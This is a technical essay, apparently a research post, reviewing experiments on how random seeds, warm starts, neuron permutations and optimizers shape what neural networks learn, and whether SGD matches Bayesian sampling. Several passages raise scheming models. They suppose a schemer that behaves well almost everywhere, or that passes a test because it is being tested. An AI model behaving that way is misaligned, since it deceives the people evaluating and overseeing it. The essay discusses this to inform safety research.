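| Added to plain SGD | Random start, % | Start from random labels, % |
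|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 94.7 | 94.2 |

With plain SGD, accuracy varied by less than a percentage point between seeds, while adding the extra stage lowered it by 29 points. Ordinary training can reach the bad solutions from a starting point that is easy to make, but repeating the normal protocol would never have revealed them. From that starting point, plain SGD changed the weights just enough to fit the new labels, moving them only about a quarter as far, relative to their final size, as it did from a random start.

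Much of the memory disappeared once the protocol included a force that kept acting after the network fitted its data, such as the penalty on squared weights. If we apply the rule for frozen directions to the learning rates and penalty that Liu and colleagues used, about 4 per cent of a starting difference would survive 350 passes over CIFAR-10. That agrees with the penalty's partial success, though a linear rule is only a rough guide to a deep network. Momentum alone closed nearly the whole gap, which shrinkage can't explain. At the setting they used, momentum makes each gradient eventually move the weights ten times as far, so it probably works more like a much higher learning rate.

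Adding random noise to the labels throughout training also helps a network leave a poor solution. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) started from a network made by a similar method, with zero training loss and 48 per cent accuracy on new images. Ordinary SGD would have stayed there. Label noise kept the weights moving, and accuracy rose to within 1 per cent of what ordinary SGD reached from a random start. A second network, first trained on the full dataset at every step, started at 76 per cent and recovered completely.

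These experiments show why the size of a lasting effect matters, as well as whether it exists. When the second stage of training used plain SGD, the first stage determined the result. When the second stage used both the penalty and augmentation, the same bad start changed the result by half a percentage point. The two cases therefore support opposite conclusions about path dependence.

### Warm starts and the order of the data

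Developers wouldn't train a useful model to memorize random labels first, but a warm start is an ordinary practice. When new data arrive, the developer continues training from the existing weights instead of starting from scratch. In 2020, Ash and Adams found that image classifiers trained first on half of a dataset and then on all of it often did worse on new images than classifiers trained on all of it from the beginning, even though both fitted the training data about equally well. Shrinking the old weights and adding a little noise before the second stage removed most of the disadvantage. This again fits the idea that the weights retain the effects of the first stage until something erases them.

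Either the seed or the protocol can determine the order of the data. When a program shuffles the examples, the seed fixes the order. The copies in the branching experiments of Frankle and colleagues differed in their shuffling and in the random distortions of the images, so the results give an upper limit on the effect of shuffling. Before the run becomes stable, shuffling can change the final region, and afterwards it can change only the position within that region. When a developer decides that one kind of data should come before another, the order is part of the protocol and this limit no longer applies. For example, no shuffle of correctly labelled data could produce a run that trains on random labels before correct ones.

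The effect of a deliberate change also depends on when it is made. Ly and Gong describe a critical learning period, in which disturbances affect the outcome more than they do later. In their geometric interpretation, competing basins take up more of the space around the network's weights early in a run. This interpretation concerns small disturbances. A deliberate change can be large and continue for thousands of steps, so it may still redirect a run long after the noise of ordinary training no longer can.

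A 2025 conference talk, *Same features, different encodings*, reports experiments that made networks learn the same task in two ways, either by improving steadily on training and new examples together or by grokking. The tasks were modular addition, MNIST and recognizing the phases of a simple model of a magnet. Using both ways on each task allows a direct comparison of what the networks learn.

The forum post on path dependence also says that if early choices persist, a developer can examine a model in the middle of training, while it is still simpler, and expect the findings to hold at the end. The branching experiments support this for image classifiers, but only for the choice of region. Grokking could make such a check fail. Findings from inspecting the transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97 soon after it fitted its training examples would not have held for the general solution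 it reached much later.

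## Do runs that end in different places learn different things?

Changing a single starting weight can send a run to a different part of weight space, but the resulting network often computes the same function.

### Renumbering the neurons

Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes

f(x) = v₁ max(0, u₁x) + v₂ max(0, u₂x)

With u = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1), the first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, and the output is the absolute value |x|. With u = (−1, 1) and the same v, the two neurons swap roles and the output is still |x|. Halfway between these two sets of weights, u is (0, 0) and the output is zero for every input. The straight line between these two perfect networks therefore crosses a barrier.

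The n neurons in a layer can be arranged in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders. If no two neurons are identical, each order gives different weights but the same function. Ten neurons have about 3.6 million orders, and 512 neurons have more than 10¹¹⁶⁶. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number for a network with three layers of 512 neurons at 10³⁴⁹⁸, compared with about 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

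No run could visit that many copies, so no run mixes among them. This failure to mix is harmless. If the starting weights of the neurons in a layer are independent draws from one distribution, any renumbering of a start is as probable as the start itself. SGD on the same batches then produces the same run with the neurons renumbered throughout. Over many seeds, runs therefore end equally often in each copy, just as they would at equilibrium. The copies also make no difference to a counting argument, because the factor n! multiplies the numbers of scheming and non-scheming networks alike. (This is exact only for networks without duplicate neurons. A network with k identical neurons in a layer has n!/k! copies.)

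### Do permutations explain the barriers?

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that SGD solutions will probably have no barrier between them once we renumber their neurons in the right order. If so, many of the separate regions that runs reach are copies of a single region.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the conjecture. In the weak form, any two networks have a reordering that removes the barrier between them, but the reordering may depend on the pair. In the strong form, one reordering of each network removes the barriers between all of them at once. Only the strong form implies a single shared region, since reordering networks B and C to match network A could still leave a barrier between B and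 C. The paper conjectures that the two forms are not equivalent for SGD solutions.

Testing either form requires searching through an astronomical number of orders. The fastest method that Ainsworth and colleagues propose goes through the layers one at a time. In each layer, it finds the order that makes the second network's weights most similar to the first's, holding the other layers fixed, and it repeats the process until no order changes. It takes seconds to minutes and needs no data.

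Reordering removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST and between sufficiently wide versions of ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. A barrier remained for ResNet20 at its ordinary width, which is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' failure to lower barriers by reordering the same type of network. On ImageNet the barrier fell by 67 per cent, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would remove the rest of it. But the barrier may not shrink steadily with width. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, found that for two-layer networks trained to imitate a "teacher" network, the barrier left after reordering falls, rises and falls again as width increases, a pattern known as double descent.

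Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network, because failing to find a suitable reordering doesn't show that none exists. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, though SGD doesn't normally find them. So the absence of barriers, where it holds, is a property of the solutions that training reaches, not of all good solutions.

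### Symmetries in transformers

Reordering works much less well for transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) attribute this to symmetries that reordering leaves out. An attention head, the part of a transformer that relates different positions in a text, uses its query matrix Q and key matrix K only through the product QKᵀ. We can multiply Q by any invertible matrix M and K by the inverse transpose of M without changing that product. We can also rotate the vector that passes from layer to layer if we rotate every layer's weights to compensate. These changes are continuous, so a transformer has infinitely many equivalent copies. Using such symmetries, Theus and colleagues found the first straight lines with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between independently trained image transformers.

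Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this approach to larger models. They start from the alignment that brings the two sets of weights closest together, then use gradient descent to adjust the continuous symmetries to reduce the loss along the line. None of these adjustments changes the original model's function. The table gives the barriers they measured on ImageNet for the image classifier ViT-Large and on Wikipedia text for three Pythia language models.

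| Alignment | ViT-Large | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Closest weights | 6.48 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned for one model, earlier method | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Learned for both models | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 4.60 means that the typical probability of the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) falls a hundredfold at the worst point on the line. With a barrier of 0.23, it falls by about a fifth. Bringing the weights closer together did little to lower the barrier, and raised it for two of the three language models. So a large barrier after weight matching is poor evidence that two transformers have learned different things.

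The barrier stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B. Li and Shen infer that scale isn't the only factor, and that training data, initialization and optimization may also matter. Their method may also miss some symmetries. Much of the apparent separation between large networks probably comes from symmetry, but a small barrier remains even in the most favourable cases.

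Two networks can behave differently even when the barrier between them is zero. In the two-weight linear model, a line of zero loss connects runs that make different predictions for a new input. In a more realistic example, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on separate parts of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network saw 20 per cent of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80 per cent of those from the rest, and the other saw the reverse. After reordering, the average of the two had a lower test loss than either network, even though each had presumably learned to recognize different classes best.

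Conversely, the two networks that compute |x| behave identically even though a barrier separates them. We therefore have to compare behaviour directly to find out whether two runs learned different things.

### Averages and individual predictions

How much runs differ depends on whether we measure their overall accuracy or compare their results image by image. Suppose every run classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images in the same way, and gets each of the other 1,000 right with probability one half, independently. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs is then only 0.16 percentage points, because the errors largely cancel. But for any two runs, there are about 500 images, or 5 per cent of the test set, that one gets right and the other gets wrong. With a million images in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.016 points, but the 5 per cent stays the same.

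Keller Jordan found a similar pattern in 2023 in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy on a fixed test set varied noticeably between runs, but he estimated that accuracy on the population the test images were drawn from hardly varied. Runs with the same training setup were therefore about equally good, even though they made different mistakes. A developer who compares only accuracy or loss would conclude that the seed makes little difference.

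When Ly and Gong trained a small VGG network on MNIST with half the labels wrong, pairs of runs with nearly identical starting weights ended up disagreeing on about 2.9 per cent of inputs. Making the starting weights more alike didn't reduce this figure. Renumbering neurons can't explain the disagreement, because it doesn't change a network's predictions. The result was similar for 32 measures of how much two networks differ.

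A disagreement rate of 2.9 per cent is small, given that Ly and Gong found that nearly half of such pairs reached different end points in weight space. Most of the differences between those end points had no effect on the network's answers. But the rate depends on the inputs, and these networks were tested on inputs much like their training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Runs can differ more on unfamiliar inputs. In the two-weight model, all runs agree on the training input and differ only on inputs whose answers the training example doesn't determine.

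McCoy, Min and Linzen found an extreme case of this in a language model in 2019. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on ordinary test examples ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences with subject and object exchanged, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

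A classifier can do well on the ordinary examples by checking whether the two sentences share the same words, or by using their grammar. The training data rarely distinguish the two strategies, so chance plays a large part in which one a run learns. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. A training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently when deployed. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

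Such differences can coincide with barriers. Juneja and colleagues reported in 2022 that fine-tuned text classifiers formed clusters, with low loss on the lines within a cluster and barriers between clusters. When judging whether one sentence implied another, models in one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while models in another relied on rules of thumb about syntax, so the region a run reached was informative about what the network had learned. Renumbering is an unlikely explanation for these barriers, because fine-tuning begins from shared weights and probably doesn't move the neurons far enough to exchange their roles.

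This kind of non-mixing could matter for a counting argument, because the share of runs that ends up with each strategy depends on the protocol. BERT is a small model, though, and larger models may learn the grammatical strategy more reliably.

Outcomes can be similar even when a task barely constrains them. For example, any digit is an acceptable answer to a request for a random one, so models could easily develop different preferences. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied 15 such tasks in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, two families of open language models. Before fine-tuning, different wordings of the request produced very different distributions of answers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, made nearly all the wordings produce the same distribution. That distribution closely matched one the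 pretrained model already gave for some wording.

The team also found that a distribution from one family's pretrained model could predict the distribution that fine-tuning produced in the other family. A shared tendency in the pretraining text could therefore determine a choice that the task leaves open. But the two families come from the same institute and have similar fine-tuning recipes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. The study compared training stages and model families, not repeated runs with different seeds.

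### Language models across seeds

Studying how seeds affect language models requires many complete pretraining runs. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues released the PolyPythias, a set of ten runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. They found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs.

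Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs for each size to compare the models' predictions more closely. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If two models give the distributions p and q, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

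where the sum runs over all tokens s. It is zero if the models agree exactly and grows as their predictions separate. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on.

For the first 16 steps, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence between seeds hardly changed. The divergence then fell sharply until about step 256, as the models learned how common each token is and made nearly the same prediction in every context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context, and the runs moved apart. After that, the runs slowly converged again, faster in larger models. The smallest models hardly converged and ended about as far apart as they had started.

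The loss fell throughout, even while the runs were moving apart. This can happen when models improve overall but develop different mistaken preferences. For example, suppose that two of four tokens are equally likely to come next and the other two never do. Two models that give each token a probability of 0.25 agree perfectly and have a loss of 1.39. If one model then moves to (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and the other to (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), both losses fall to 1.06, but the KL divergence between the models rises from 0 to 0.44.

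The overall average hides a lot of variation between tokens. Predictions for common words, and for function words such as "the" and "of", became similar across seeds. Predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more. For rare tokens, the models' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a similar sequence of phases in a test of grammar. In BERT models trained with different seeds, they saw the last two phases, but the earliest saved versions came too late in training to show the first two.

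Their results don't necessarily conflict with the consistency that van der Wal and colleagues found, because benchmark scores can match even when individual predictions differ. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that even a correlation between predictions can mislead. If two models predict only from token frequencies, and one is much more confident than the other, their predictions will be almost perfectly correlated but their distributions will differ.

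The trend with size suggests that the average predictions of much larger models should agree more closely across seeds. This is plausible on familiar text, because models that perfectly fitted the distribution behind the training data would all make the same predictions. But the largest of these models has 410 million weights, so extending the trend to models many times larger is a long extrapolation. The experiments also stop at pretraining, while developers train deployed models further to follow instructions and pursue goals.

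Agreement on average would also be weak evidence of agreement in rare situations. If two models differ in only one context in 100,000, with a KL divergence of 5 there, the average divergence rises by only 0.00005. A random sample of 4,662 contexts would have less than a 5 per cent chance of including such a context. A schemer that behaves well in nearly all situations would differ from an honest model in this way. Larger models may therefore agree increasingly closely on ordinary text while their behaviour in unusual situations still depends on the seed.

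### Traits relevant to safety

Testing whether the seed affects a disposition requires repeating a training recipe with different seeds and measuring the disposition each time. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They note that fine-tuning large models with several seeds is rare because it is expensive. Cognitive biases are a limited proxy for scheming, but they are behavioural tendencies that nobody deliberately trained into the models, and some, such as stereotyping, matter to safety themselves.

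The team fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each. They measured most of the biases by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to the same question with a misleading element added. For instance, they asked what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether it should be more than 74 per cent. The normalized difference gives a score between −1 and 1, where zero means no systematic bias.

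On average, the bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Some biases hardly changed, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Someone who tests only one fine-tuned model could therefore conclude that a recipe doesn't produce a particular bias when another run of the same recipe would show it.

Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each pretrained model on the other's instruction data, again with three seeds, to compare the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning. They represented each fine-tuned model by its 32 scores. Models from the same pretrained model were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models from different ones. Models with the same fine-tuning data were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for models with different data. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases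 and that the seed adds a small amount of variation.

The comparison supports the first part of this conclusion, but the groups overlap heavily, since 1.18 is not much less than 1.33. When the team averaged scores over three seeds, the averages correlated with the original fine-tuned models' scores at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which accounts for about a quarter and a third of the variation in scores between biases. Seed noise could explain these low correlations, but so could the team's use of a less compute-intensive fine-tuning method and, for T5, a smaller sample of the data.

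The experiment also varied only the fine-tuning seed. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, pretraining data and pretraining seed, so a difference between them could come from any of these. If a disposition depends on the pretraining seed, every fine-tuned version of one pretrained model could inherit it, and repeating the fine-tuning would make it look like a stable result of the protocol.

Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the spread. If a score follows a normal distribution across seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true standard deviation is from about half to more than six times the measured value. Averaging over 32 biases makes the overall estimate more reliable, but not the estimate for any one bias.

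Rare traits are even harder to assess. If none of three independent runs shows a trait, the trait could still appear in up to 63 per cent of runs, at the same level of confidence. Ten runs without the trait lower this limit to 26 per cent, and a hundred lower it to 3 per cent. These limits hold only if the test detects the trait whenever it is present, which is doubtful for a model that behaves well because it is being tested.

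## Why do finite runs resemble Bayesian sampling?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained small classifiers up to a million times and counted how often they learned each function. The counts closely matched those obtained without training, by drawing random weights, keeping only the draws that fit the training data, and recording which functions they compute. Real runs stay dependent on their starting weights and don't mix between basins, so the agreement needs an explanation other than equilibrium, which would otherwise be the natural one.

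### Random weights as a prior

A choice of weights determines a function, and many different choices determine the same one. If we draw weights from the initialization distribution, each function f has some probability P(f), called its prior. The posterior keeps only the functions that fit every example in the training set S:

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the total prior of all the functions that fit the data. Suppose only three functions fit, with priors of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸. Their posteriors are about 98, 1 and 1 per cent. Conditioning on the data rules out the other functions but keeps the ratios between these three the same. Mingard and colleagues compare the posterior, P_B(f | S), with P_SGD(f | S), the share of training runs that end at f.

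The prior over functions is extremely uneven. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions from such inputs to such an output, and the network can compute almost all of them. In up to ten billion draws, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared in about 1 per cent of draws. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a list of their outputs compresses well. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. To explain why trained networks generalize, Valle Pérez and colleagues then assumed informally that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data.

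### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues tested this assumption mainly on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones, and stopped each run after the first pass in which it classified all the images correctly. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which still leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. Other experiments used convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on ionosphere data, with 50 or 100 test items each.

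Random guessing would never fit 10,000 images, so the team approximated the posterior. As the layers of a randomly initialized network get wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. An exact formula gives the result of conditioning a normal distribution on known values, so the team could sample the posterior directly when the loss was squared error. Cross-entropy loss required a further approximation, and the agreement was looser.

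The squared-error experiment compared a million SGD runs with a million draws from the Bayesian posterior. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior draws. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each distribution. For these common functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the test images was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior.

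Four other optimizers, including Adam, also roughly followed the posterior, but they fell into two visibly different groups. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. Multiplying the learning rate by four at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14 per cent, and the most common functions then had almost the same probabilities as at batch size 128 with the original learning rate. Those two settings have the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, which acts as the temperature in the simplest theory of SGD noise. With squared error, larger batches improved generalization, so the effect of batch size also depends on the loss.

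The agreement broke down when the team gave 20 per cent of the training images random labels. The functions found by both methods still held 99.3 per cent of the posterior probability, but only 24.3 per cent of training runs ended at one of them. The average error was 13.4 per cent after training and 5.8 per cent under the posterior. Mingard and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a flatter posterior. When functions differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, only a very strong bias in training would disrupt the agreement, but a weaker bias is enough when the differences are smaller.

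### Agreement without mixing

The distribution of trained weights across runs can match the posterior exactly *because* each run keeps part of its initialization. In the two-weight linear model with training input (1, 1) and target 2, training moves the sum w₁ + w₂ to 2 and doesn't change the difference w₁ − w₂. Suppose the starting weights are independent and normal, with mean zero and the same variance. Their sum and difference are then independent, so conditioning on a sum of 2 doesn't change the distribution of the difference. The posterior therefore has the sum fixed at 2 and the difference distributed as it was at initialization, which is the same distribution that training produces.

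The match would disappear if noise pushed runs along the line of perfect fits, or if weight decay brought them all close to (1, 1). Mingard and colleagues cite a general proof by Matthews and others that, in linear regression, gradient descent from a normal initialization gives exact posterior samples.

The match also depends on how the starting weights vary. If w₁ starts with variance 4 and w₂ with variance 1, the posterior assigns more of the required change to w₁, since its starting value was less certain. The prediction for (1, 0) then has mean 1.6 and variance 0.8 under the posterior. Gradient descent still changes both weights equally, so its predictions have mean 1 and variance 1.25. They differ from the posterior even though the trained weights still depend on the starting weights.

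For deeper networks, the corresponding explanation is that training moves the network from its starting point to a nearby function that fits the data. A function that occupies a lot of the weight space probably has many starting points close to it, so many runs reach it. Mingard and colleagues compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, where evolution first reaches the structures that random sequences produce most often. Evolution doesn't need to reach a steady state for this to happen. They think the comparison may suit their experiments better than equilibrium physics, because most of their runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data.

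Only parts of this explanation have evidence. The linear case is a theorem, and the experiment with random labels supports the claim that agreement depends on very unequal volumes. But the team didn't measure how far a run's final function was from its starting point, or map which starting points led to which functions.

One of their comparisons suggests that short movements aren't enough to explain the resemblance. In the limit of an infinitely wide network and an infinitesimal learning rate, where the neural tangent kernel describes training, each weight hardly moves. If small movements were enough, this limit should agree especially well with the posterior. But ten million samples from it missed functions that accounted for 22.5 per cent of the posterior and 34.2 per cent of ordinary SGD runs.

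Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tested this more directly by starting SGD from random weights that already fitted 16 training images. If SGD only moved to the nearest fitting function, it would have stayed where it started. Instead, training almost always improved accuracy on new images, and the final networks looked no different from those trained from ordinary starts. This result depends on the stopping rule, since a run that stopped at the first perfect fit would have kept the original function. But Mingard and colleagues also trained for 64 further passes with one optimizer and still found good agreement with Bayesian sampling, so early stopping can't fully explain their result.

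### What a logarithmic plot can hide

Mingard and colleagues compare probabilities on logarithmic axes, where each point is one function and perfect agreement would put every point on the diagonal. Such a plot can show that two distributions favour the same few functions out of 10³⁰, but it makes moderate differences in how often a rare trait occurs hard to see.

Suppose 1 per cent of the fitting volume has some trait, and training makes each function with the trait five times as likely relative to the others. The share of runs with the trait becomes

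(5 × 0.01) / (5 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 4.8 per cent

On the plot, the points with the trait shift by about 0.7 on the log10 scale, a factor of about five, and the rest barely move. If the log10 probabilities have a standard deviation of 1 and 1 per cent of the points have the trait, this shift lowers a perfect correlation only to about 0.998. A preference of up to tenfold for or against the trait is roughly within the scatter that Mingard and colleagues report. It would put the trait's share anywhere between 0.1 and 9 per cent, a range that could matter a great deal for an outcome such as scheming.

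Their own figures imply at least one difference of this size. About 2.3 per cent of the SGD runs ended at functions that the posterior sample didn't include. We can estimate the total probability of everything a sample missed from the share of draws that occurred only once, a rule due to Good and Turing. The posterior sample contained 913 functions shared with SGD and at most about 400 others, so at most about 1,300 of its million draws can have been unique. The missed functions therefore have a combined posterior of about 0.13 per cent or less, yet SGD reached some of them in 2.3 per cent of runs. Training favoured this group by a factor of at least 17 or so. (Some of the excess may come from the Gaussian-process approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks.)

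The number of points on the plot also overstates how much evidence there is. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is approximately the product of one factor for each image. Suppose only three images are hard, with error rates of 30, 10 and 2 per cent under the posterior and 35, 12 and 3 per cent under SGD. There are then eight possible functions, one for each combination of right and wrong answers on these images. The function that gets all three right has probability 0.62 under the posterior and 0.55 under SGD, and the one that gets all three wrong has probability 0.0006 and 0.0013. All eight points would lie close to the diagonal over about three orders of magnitude, although the methods agree only on roughly how hard three images are. Similar agreement about hard images could produce much of the observed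 correlation, and it wouldn't show whether the networks behave alike on inputs outside the test set.

### Guessing the weights

With very small training sets, researchers can sample the posterior without a Gaussian process. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew weights uniformly at random until a network classified every training example correctly, a method they call guess-and-check. The resulting networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions that generalize well occupy much more of the weight space than those that generalize badly.

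Peleg and Hein traced the similarity to the unusual initialization used by Chiang and colleagues, who started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. These weights are so large that once a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are nearly zero, and SGD therefore stops improving early. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from this start reached 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images, and guess-and-check reached 82.8 per cent. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guess-and-check didn't change.

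The posterior also doesn't fully describe training. In the tested networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change any classification, so the scale of the initialization doesn't affect the posterior over classifications. Yet it had a large effect on what SGD learned. Widening the network also improved SGD, but left the networks found by guess-and-check about as accurate as before. Adding layers consistently hurt guess-and-check, while SGD either got worse or stayed the same.

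The architecture matters as well as the optimizer. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalize because the usual architectures compute simple functions for most random weights. Chiang and colleagues' result disappeared with an architecture designed to lack this bias toward simple functions.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested whether the disagreement comes from the size of the training set. Guess-and-check is practical only for a few dozen examples, whereas a study by Yang and others used larger datasets and found that typical networks that fit the training data often generalized as well as SGD or better. Pakman and colleagues used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which took more than three weeks in some runs,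 to estimate how many weight settings fit the training data at each level of test accuracy. The algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings and adds a penalty to a level of accuracy each time it visits, which makes another visit less likely. Once the walk visits all levels equally often, the total penalty on each level gives the number of networks there.

The table compares the most common accuracy among random networks that fit the training data with the average accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set. The gap is in percentage points. The error ratio, calculated from the reported results, is the random networks' error divided by the trained networks' error.

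| Dataset and network | Gap, 30 examples | Gap, 600 examples | Error ratio, 30 | Error ratio, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

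Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the dataset grows, which would reconcile the earlier studies. The gap in percentage points shrinks in every row, but this is partly because both methods make fewer errors with more data, which leaves less room for a gap. On MNIST, the ratio of the random networks' errors to the trained networks' errors was higher at 600 examples than at 30. The result is clearer on Fashion-MNIST, where this ratio fell along with the gap. Mingard and colleagues also provide some support for the general trend, as they found closer agreement between individual functions when the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. None of these experiments is close to the size of a language model.

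There is now a theoretical reason to expect random fitting networks to generalize. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study ReLU networks whose weights are uniform among all those that fit the data. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, there are many ways to embed it in a larger one of width W and depth D and vary the remaining weights. These variants occupy so much volume that the error on new examples falls roughly as wdWD/n, where n is the number of examples. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. (The bound also has constants and logarithmic factors, so 300,000 examples might not be enough.)

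Madhow and Wang also prove that random fitting networks can generalize when some of the training labels are wrong. This is consistent with the experiment by Mingard and colleagues in which the posterior did much better than SGD on partly random labels. The theorem explains why the posterior can generalize, but doesn't show whether training samples from it. In some models, volume gives the wrong prediction for training.

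### Mixing in predictions

A process can mix in its predictions without mixing in its weights, as Li, Lyu and Arora conjectured for normalized networks. Izmailov and colleagues studied this in 2021 by sampling the posterior of image and text classifiers with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that follows the gradient for many steps between samples. They used hundreds of specialized processors to run much longer chains than usual. Chains from different starting points agreed well in their predictions on test inputs, but less well in their weights.

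The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training mixes this way, because the sampler followed a different rule and did far more computation per sample. The researchers also compared predictions one input at a time, as in the tests of the Fast Equilibrium conjecture.

Izmailov and colleagues also found that the posterior did surprisingly badly on corrupted images and was less accurate than ordinary training. SGD and the posterior can therefore differ on unfamiliar inputs even when they agree on familiar ones. In an earlier study that Mingard and colleagues mention, Wenzel and others also found larger differences when they sampled finite-width networks instead of using the Gaussian-process approximation.

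### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Nobody can find a working language model by guessing weights, or train a million copies of one. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from one trained network and estimate the volume of weights around it that behave almost identically. They move away from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01. They repeat this in many directions and calculate a volume from the distances. They weight this volume by the initialization distribution, because the ordinary volume is infinite if changing some weight has no effect.

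The calculation raises each distance to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction with a 1 per cent longer distance adds about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much to the volume. A sample of a hundred or a thousand directions will probably miss the ones that dominate the volume, so the estimate is usually far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flat directions more often, using information that the Adam optimizer already stores.

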